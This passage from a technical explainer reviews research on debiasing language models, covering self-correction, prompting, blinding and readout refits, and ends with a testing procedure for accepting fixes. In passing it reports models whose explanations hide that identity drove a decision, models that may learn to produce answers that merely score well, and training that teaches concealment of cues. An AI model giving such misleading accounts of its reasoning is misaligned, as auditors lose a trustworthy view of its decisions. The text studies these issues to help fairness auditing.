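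Most of the improvement came from better first answers, not from corrections. A control model trained without the correction term scored 78.3 before a review and 44.2 after it, so the term mainly stops the review from making answers worse. It didn't clearly help the model recover from a planted stereotype. On CrowS-Pairs, after a stereotype was planted and a correction requested, the model trained with the term was 5.8 points below its normal accuracy, compared with 3.3 for the control, although it reflected more often. Feng and colleagues also report that the method works on Llama-3.1-8B, but after the first stage, Llama's scores match Qwen's to the decimal on seven of the eight benchmarks, which is hard to explain for two different models.

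### Step-by-step procedures

A more specific request may work better than telling a model to check for bias. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, turned five methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people into three-step procedures:

- Stereotype replacement: recognise the stereotype, reflect on why it may be wrong, and replace it.
- Counter-stereotypical imaging: recognise the stereotype, imagine someone who contradicts it, and add detail about that person.
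- Individuation: attend to the individual, gather details about them, and adjust the judgment.
- Perspective-taking: adopt the person's viewpoint, simulate their experience, and use it in the answer.
- Positive contact: recall a good interaction with a member of the group, describe it, and use it to challenge the stereotype.

Given the statement that women are too emotional to lead, individuation might point to Angela Merkel's 16 years as German chancellor.

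The researchers tried teaching the procedures through examples in the prompt, fine-tuning, and guided revision, in which the model revises its first answer. They tested three models on five bias benchmarks against eleven earlier methods. Guided revision, with or without fine-tuning, had the two best average ranks on every model. Fine-tuning alone helped only a little, perhaps because each run used just 500 examples of the procedures. The best results combined an average bias of about 2% with about 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. Training on gender also reduced bias on other attributes, by up to 14.8%.

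All five procedures worked about equally well, so the psychological content may matter less than the structured second attempt. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model processes social cues differently or has just learned to produce answers that score well. On two of their benchmarks, a model that chose between sentences at random would appear perfectly unbiased. The preserved reasoning scores make that explanation less likely, but they come from separate tests.

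This success seems to contradict Feng and colleagues' finding that reviews caused harm, but the two studies used different prompts, models and measures. Several of Feng and colleagues' benchmarks have definite answers, such as whether a comment is toxic, while much of the other study measures distance from neutrality. A revision that makes answers more neutral would score better on the second kind of test. A developer should therefore include questions where the evidence clearly favours one person, and check that the model still chooses that person.

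Revision can also help some groups more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, asked four small models to judge phrases that describe a person by twelve attributes, then told them to check their understanding for stereotypes. At each stage, the researchers measured how pleasant the model's representation of the word "person" was, using a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant words. The variance in pleasantness across phrases fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model, but the gap between two groups, such as tall and short people, shrank in only 53% to 70% of cases.

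Part of that discrepancy may come from measuring the gap in standard deviations. If the variance falls by 75%, the standard deviation halves, so a gap that shrinks by 40% appears to grow by 20%. The models' answers give clearer evidence of unequal treatment. Llama-3-8B switched to "cannot be evaluated" for 86.5% of the phrases describing heterosexual people that it had first judged contrary to common expectations, compared with 48.1% of such phrases describing homosexual people.

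### Several estimates or one calculation

Another kind of prompt asks for several estimates at once, in the hope that their errors cancel. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this on errors of judgment rather than on social bias. The model gave five probabilities, each with a weight, and a program computed the weighted average. One question asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher both drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. The estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, so the average was 1.925%. The same model answered 2% when asked for a single number.

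Jhang registered 45 tests in advance, some about the biases themselves and some about the format, and 11 confirmed an effect. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum set beforehand as meaningful. In that test, the format's request for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error about an event's probability by roughly 10 points when the model had already learned that the event had happened.

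A later experiment with four other models shows where the format helps. In one task, the models updated a probability on new evidence. For example, if 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but flags 10% of healthy people, a positive result means a 50% chance of disease. In the other task, the models combined the success rates of two groups, but half the prompts stated failure rates instead. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

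| Request | Updating on evidence | Combining rates | Gap between the success and failure wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five weighted estimates | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Asking the model for five estimates almost eliminated the effect of wording but made updating worse. Also asking for weights made results worse on both tasks. Ignoring the weights when averaging those answers changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from requesting the weights rather than using them.

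Plain arithmetic did best because both tasks have a known formula. The same may hold for correcting a distorted test score. If a developer knows that the test scores one group two points too low, they can give the model a definite calculation by telling it to add two points rather than to be fair. Ordinary code could do that addition more reliably than the model.

### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

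Many instructions tell the model to answer as if it had never seen an attribute, rather than to correct for it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared such answers with those a model gives when the attribute is missing. The study used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each came in eight versions that varied race and gender, plus a neutral one that mentioned neither. The table gives the average distance, in log-odds of "yes", between the model's answers to the eight versions and its answer to the neutral one.

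| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the truly blind ones, although differences between groups mostly shrank and were no longer statistically significant with the redacted copy. The instructions often changed the answers for everyone, usually towards "yes", much as the edited Gemma model in the hiring study accepted more applicants of both races. Some of the change may be a side effect of adding any instruction, because the neutral prompts had none, but a lender would still care if a fairness instruction made the model approve more loans.

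Christian and Mazor's solution is to let the model send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The copy can't use information it doesn't receive, so a correct redaction removes the effect of the stated attribute. GPT-4.1 used this option in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender and in 35% when told to answer as if it didn't know them, but never when told only not to discriminate. Its redactions never mentioned race or gender explicitly, though 18% to 33% still contained gendered pronouns. Qwen's redactions were worse. A developer could avoid both the infrequent use and the faulty redactions by having a program redact every case and send it to the copy.

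The models mostly accepted the blinded copy's answer. When judging a dispute involving the user, some occasionally overruled that answer in the user's favour, which at least makes the bias visible. But blinding has the same limits as deleting a name from a résumé. Other details can reveal the attribute, and the copy can't make a correction that depends on knowing it.

### Discarding a report because of who made it

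A model can also avoid using a person's attribute by ignoring everything that person says. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured the harm this does with a game. Two urns contain red and blue chips in opposite proportions, and the model has to work out which urn is in use. It sees one chip, then another participant reports the colour of a second chip. The participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this and has to estimate the participant's reliability, q.

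Suppose 70% of the chips in one urn are red, and 30% of those in the other. With q = 0.8, a report of red raises the probability of the mostly red urn from 50% to 62%. With q = 0.5, the report leaves the probability at 50%.

The researchers changed only the description of the participant, for example from "a white male professor" to "a Black male professor". They ran 6,600 sessions on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Although the basic prompt contained no instruction to be fair, the models often answered exactly 0.5 and almost never gave a value just above it. This suggests that they had declined to judge the participant rather than trusted them a little less. Some explained that they were not using the person's race.

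Let π be the share of sessions in which the model declines, and d the average reliability it assigns in the others. Declining lowers the participant's average reliability by

Δ = π·(d − ½)

The largest racial difference appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, at high reasoning effort.

| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reports discarded, π | 46% | 9% |
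| Reliability when judged, d | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Loss from declining, Δ | 0.46 × 0.35 = 0.16 | 0.09 × 0.31 = 0.03 |
| Average reliability, d − Δ | 0.69 | 0.78 |

An audit that left out the sessions in which the model made no judgment would suggest that it rates Black participants as slightly more reliable. Even an average over all sessions can miss the problem. Luna discarded 27% of reports from a Black male professor and 10% from a white one, but both had an average reliability of 0.77 because it rated the Black professor as more reliable when it did judge him.

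An estimate of 0.5 is defensible for someone with no track record, but it is biased to give that estimate more often to one participant than to another who has supplied the same evidence. Luna's result did not hold across models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the larger OpenAI model, discarded reports from white participants somewhat more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded about three quarters of the reports from each group, and Claude Opus 5 never discarded any, though it trusted Black participants slightly more.

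Raising Luna's reasoning effort from low to high widened the racial difference in discarded reports from 21 to 39 points. Whether the models' explanations mentioned protected identity also depended on the word used for that identity. When Luna at high effort discarded a report from a "Black" participant, its explanation mentioned protected identity 65% of the time. It did so only 3% of the time for an "Indigenous" participant, although it discarded those reports even more often. In Spanish, the OpenAI models cited identity for "afrodescendiente" but never for "negro".

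### Instructions and outcomes

Arnold and colleagues then tested two instructions that a developer might use. At low reasoning effort, warning Luna that the reports are not always accurate only slightly lowered the reliability it assigned when it made a judgment, from 0.83 to 0.77. But the share of reports it discarded rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. Telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant made it discard most reports from every group (63% to 93%), including those from participants with no description.

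Checking the estimates against the truth worked much better. In this version, the same participant made twelve reports, and after each one the model received the score

1 − (q − t)²

where t is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. For someone who tells the truth 80% of the time, an estimate of 0.8 earns 0.84 on average and an estimate of 0.5 earns 0.75, so refusing to judge has a cost.

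The score alone wasn't enough. When Luna was told that it would be scored but not whether each report was true, it discarded at least 97% of first reports and its estimate stayed at 0.5. Claude Sonnet 5 and Terra also discarded most reports, while Haiku improved and Opus didn't change. Once Luna was shown the participant's chip after each round, its estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76. The estimate followed the rule (true reports + 1) / (reports + 2), which gives 0.75 after eight true reports out of ten. In four of the five models tested this way, the difference between Black and white participants was below 0.02 by the last rounds.

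The improvement took time. Luna, Terra and Sonnet began by discarding 80% to 100% of reports from everyone, so at first they treated people equally only because they learned from nobody. The method also depends on prompt and accurate feedback, which the game supplied after every round. But an employer finds out how well people perform only if it hires them, and a supervisor's ratings may have the same bias as the original decision. Applicants whom the model always rejects would never build up a record that could correct the bias.

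## Checking that the correction lasts

A fix passes its first test with one readout, on one kind of data, before any further training of the model. These conditions are likely to change. For example, a hospital might fit a new classifier to the same image features, an employer might use the model for different jobs, or a developer might fine-tune it on last year's decisions.

The small model used earlier to explain refitting shows how easily a bias can return. After a refit on balanced data, its readout gives the biasing attribute zero weight and is right 92% of the time in every group. Suppose someone then refits the readout on new data in which the attribute agrees with the label 60% of the time, a correlation weak enough to overlook. The attribute's weight rises to 0.41, and accuracy becomes 94% when the attribute agrees with the label and 90% when it doesn't. If the new data are as skewed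 as the original training set, the bias returns in full.

Erasure prevents this as long as the transformation stays in place and the encoder stays frozen. Further training weakens the protection. Suppose the means of two groups differ by (3, 0) and the developer deletes the first coordinate. If more training changes the difference to (3, 1), the transformation still deletes only the first coordinate, so the group means now differ in the second.

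### Fitting a new readout to the same representation

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested how well bias corrections last when a model's last layer is retrained. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's professions from online biographies, after changing the training data in one of three ways. Subsampling discards biographies until each profession has equal numbers of men and women, oversampling repeats biographies to reach the same balance, and scrubbing deletes names and gendered words. They then froze each encoder and retrained the model's last layer on the original, biased data.

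Their bias score is the correlation, across professions, between the share of women in a profession and how much better the model recognises the women in it than the men. Compression measures how easily a probe can extract gender, as in the word-overlap experiments described earlier.

| Training data | Compression | Bias score before refitting | Bias score after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
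| Oversampled | 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling appeared to be by far the best fix until the refit, which undid most of its improvement. The subsampled model's compression was not significantly different from the unfixed model's, so the encoder had hardly changed. Scrubbing kept almost all of its improvement after the refit, although that improvement was small by this score.

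Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as a warning sign that a fix is superficial. It is useful for comparing versions of one trained model, but the absolute numbers mean little, since an untrained RoBERTa network scored 5.6.

A fix can keep part of its effect after refitting. In a second task, which involved working out which person a pronoun refers to, the model did 6.6 points better on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on those that didn't. Adding copies of the training texts with the genders swapped reduced this gap to 2.3 points. After refitting, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the unfixed model, so the fix kept just over half of its benefit.

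### Features that training bypasses

A bias can also return without a new readout if training has only taught the model to avoid triggering it. The best-known demonstration concerns toxic language, not a bias in the sense used here. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found vectors in GPT-2 medium that make toxic words more likely when the input activates them. They then trained the model on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

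After DPO training, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors barely changed. Small changes spread over many layers had shifted the activations so that they triggered these vectors less. When Lee and colleagues made the vectors easier to activate again, toxicity returned to its original level, with no loss of fluency compared with the DPO-trained model.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later corrected part of this account. It set the toxic neurons in several original models to the activations they have after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction must come from elsewhere. The reversal experiment still shows that the old vectors are enough to bring the behaviour back. But it required access to the model's weights, and it doesn't show how often ordinary use or further training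 would bring the behaviour back.

### Whether internal measures predict bias in an application

Checking a representation once would be much cheaper than testing every application built on it. Researchers call measures of the model itself intrinsic and measures of a finished application extrinsic. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared the two across hundreds of trained models. Their intrinsic measure was WEAT, a standard association test for word embeddings. For a word w, let s(w) be its average similarity to one set of words, such as male terms, minus its average similarity to another, such as female terms. WEAT compares two further sets, such as career words X and family words Y:

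(average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s)

Researchers made embeddings more or less biased on purpose, either by changing the training text or by moving words in the finished embedding. They then used these embeddings in systems that resolve pronouns in English or detect hate speech in English and Spanish. Bias in the embeddings did not correlate consistently with bias in the systems. For pronouns, the correlation was moderately positive with word2vec embeddings and absent with fastText embeddings. In some hate speech tests, it was negative.

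Part of the problem was that the two measures didn't cover the same bias. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the correlation depended on the data used. An internal measure correlated strongly with bias in classifying biographies, but the correlation nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers computed the measure on a different dataset.

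An internal measure therefore seems to predict well only when it covers the same bias on similar inputs. A developer who has such inputs can usually test the application directly.

Newer studies report much stronger links, but they measure something else. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) notes that "intrinsic" used to refer only to the geometry of embeddings and now sometimes includes a model's performance on tasks. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues used one behavioural measure throughout, the difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains "he" and when it contains "she". Across 40 occupations, the correlation between results from plain text continuation and multiple-choice prompts was at least 0.94 in four models. The correlation between the base model and its instruction-tuned version was 0.98 to 0.99 in two model families.

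A bias can shrink while the correlation stays high, because if every gap halves, the correlation between the old and new gaps is still 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap fell from 22.0 points in plain continuation to 9.9 with a prompt, although the pattern across occupations hardly changed. A developer can use correlations like these to choose which occupations to check, but not to judge whether the gaps are small enough.

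Prompt-based fixes didn't carry over between models either. A prompt that first replaced gendered terms with neutral placeholders reduced the average gap in Llama 3 8B from 27.8 to 5.7 points, and the correlation with the original bias from 0.98 to 0.69. In Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, the correlation stayed above 0.9.

### Debiasing before fine-tuning

If debiasing a base model also protected every model fine-tuned from it, one developer could do the debiasing for everyone. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) gave some early support for this. The researchers trained a language model to do one or more tasks without bias, replaced its last layer, and fine-tuned it on a new task with no further correction. They report that this reduced bias in the new task.

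Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, got a very different result by removing directions instead. They estimated a bias subspace in RoBERTa's word embeddings, with directions v of length 1, and replaced each embedding h with

h − γ·Σ (h·v)·v

The edit subtracts γ times each embedding's component in the bias subspace, so γ = 1 is ordinary erasure. The model was then fine-tuned to identify professions from biographies with the pronouns deleted. The edit reduced the bias measured in the pre-trained model, but after fine-tuning the gaps between men and women were much the same at every value of γ. The model still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. Even at γ = 50, which reverses the component and makes it 49 times as large, the gaps correlated at 0.96 with those of the unedited model.

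Most of the gaps seem to come from the fine-tuning data. A network that started from random weights, and so had no pre-training bias to pass on, ended up with a similar pattern (correlation 0.93). In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women in a profession went with a 6.5% increase in the rate at which the model recognised women in that profession relative to men. A large reduction in the bias measured before fine-tuning went with a change of only 0.5%.

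Pre-training mattered more in a second task, detecting toxic comments. There the correlation between the gaps with and without pre-training was 0.64, and randomising the weights somewhat reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases.

Balancing the fine-tuning data didn't help in the study by Steed and colleagues, but subsampling greatly reduced the bias score in the study by Orgad and colleagues. Pronouns may explain the difference. Balancing can stop a model from relying on "she", but Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns, leaving only subtler cues such as "mother".

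The main recent test is more favourable to early debiasing, though not by much. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, gave three language models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". They then trained the models to close this gap, with a loss that included

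(p(stereotyped answer) − p(opposite answer))²

Training without the squared term drove Gemma-2's average probability for the stereotyped answer from 0.81 to 0, which only reversed the stereotype. Including the term reduced the gap between the two answers by 85% to 93% in all three models.

They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA to predict income, employment or credit risk from descriptions that stated the person's sex. The table shows the equalised-odds gap, the difference in error rates between men and women, with and without the earlier debiasing.

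| Model | Income | Employment | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.300, 0.280 | 0.275, 0.265 | 0.130, 0.240 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.315, 0.280 | 0.258, 0.244 | 0.221, 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.399, 0.362 | 0.318, 0.288 | 0.214, 0.109 |

The gap shrank in eight of the nine cases, but the median reduction was only 9%. In the remaining case, Llama on credit risk, the gap nearly doubled. The credit dataset is small and each figure is an average over only three splits of the data, so the large changes in that column, in either direction, are unreliable.

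Arzaghi and colleagues also froze the models and fitted a logistic regression to their representations. On the employment data, Llama's gap was 0.268. Early debiasing reduced it to 0.258, adding training examples with the sex changed reduced it to 0.262, and doing both reduced it to 0.167. Gemma and Phi showed the same pattern there, but it didn't appear in the other two datasets. Early debiasing may therefore be a useful supplement, but it can't replace correcting the data or the readout for the task.

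### Whether a model relearns what it has lost

Erased information can come back, but the evidence for this is less direct than the evidence about bypassed features. The gaps returned in Steed and colleagues' experiment even though they had edited the embeddings first. They measured the gaps rather than the deleted directions, so the model may have restored those directions or found other cues that served the same purpose, though the result is the same for the people it misclassifies.

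The comparison isn't entirely fair to erasure, because it tests erasure followed by training on biased data. A corrected readout would also fail that test, since neither method lasts once the encoder trains again on inputs that reveal the attribute.

### Biases that survive post-training

After pre-training a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it to follow instructions and give preferred answers. This post-training often leaves stereotypes in place. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models at more than 780 points in training to measure how often they preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pre-training, and later stages changed it little overall.

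They also tested whether post-trained models still use the same internal representations. They added noise to the word for a social group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype, and then restored the original activation at one place at a time. Activations from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as its own did, and vice versa. This held for three model families, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

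Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. That goes further than their evidence, because they studied ordinary post-training, not training aimed at these stereotypes. A model's decisions can also change while its sentence preferences persist. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, for example, the newer models no longer favoured White applicants, although the comparison can't separate the effects of post-training from those of other differences between the models.

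Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did their own post-training and measured bias against African American English. They compared the traits a model associates with the writer of a text in that dialect and the writer of the same text in standard English. Three methods of preference training barely changed the overall pattern of Llama 3 8B's associations, but its associations with explicit racial terms were easier to change. Supervised instruction training beforehand made the dialect associations harder to shift, with an average change of 0.05 instead of 0.18. The preference data mostly concerned general helpfulness and harmlessness, so there was little reason to expect it to correct a dialect bias.

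*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that the weight changes used to debias base versions of Llama and Mistral also worked well when applied to the instruction-tuned versions. The researchers infer that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be essentially unbiased too. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they applied the correction after fine-tuning, and the results of Steed and colleagues give good reason to doubt it.

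### A test sequence for accepting a fix

These failures suggest a series of tests, each covering a change that could undo the fix.

1. **Set limits first.** Before any test, the developer writes down the largest gap and the largest loss of accuracy that the application can tolerate. If the model needs the attribute to make a correction, the limit should apply to people of equal true quality, not to group averages.

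2. **Test the finished application.** This takes new counterfactual pairs or labelled groups, and the prompts that the application will really use. The fix goes back unless the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the limit. Suppose the limit is one percentage point and 5% of pairs get different decisions. A measured gap of 0.2 points passes with 4,000 pairs (an interval of −0.5 to 0.9) but not with 400 (−2.0 to 2.4). A gap that isn't statistically significant is not enough for a pass. An unexplained change in the overall acceptance rate should also send the fix back, and the model's explanations shouldn't count as evidence, since training can teach it to conceal a cue.

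3. **Change the data.** The developer repeats the test with other jobs, another hospital or reworded prompts, and reports each group separately. Averages can hide a lot. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random seed, and the overall bias score varied by 3.9 points while the score for physical appearance varied by 19.4. Any group whose gap clearly exceeds the limit sends the fix back, and a group too small to judge needs more data.

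4. **Change the readout.** If other people will reuse the representation, the developer freezes it and fits new readouts, including nonlinear ones, to the original biased data. The unfixed model goes through the same procedure for comparison. If the two end up with similar gaps, the fix belongs only to the old readout. That is acceptable when nobody will use another one. Otherwise the fix goes back, or every new readout needs its own correction and its own test.

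5. **Train further.** The developer runs the next planned round of fine-tuning on copies of the fixed and unfixed models, with several random seeds, and repeats the second and third tests. A gap above the limit sends the fix back even if internal measures still look good. Often the simplest remedy is to apply the correction after the last round of training.

6. **Try to bring the bias back.** Prompts that draw attention to the attribute are a good start, such as the one that told a mortgage model to treat names as signs of "social credibility". If a prompt that users could plausibly write restores the bias, the fix goes back. A reversal that requires editing the weights matters mainly when outsiders will have them.

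7. **Repeat after release.** Every change to the model, the prompt or the people it judges calls for the second test again. The deletion rule in Article 4a makes this awkward for tests that use real people's sensitive data, but the developer can keep a reserve of invented counterfactual pairs that nobody has used to tune the fix.
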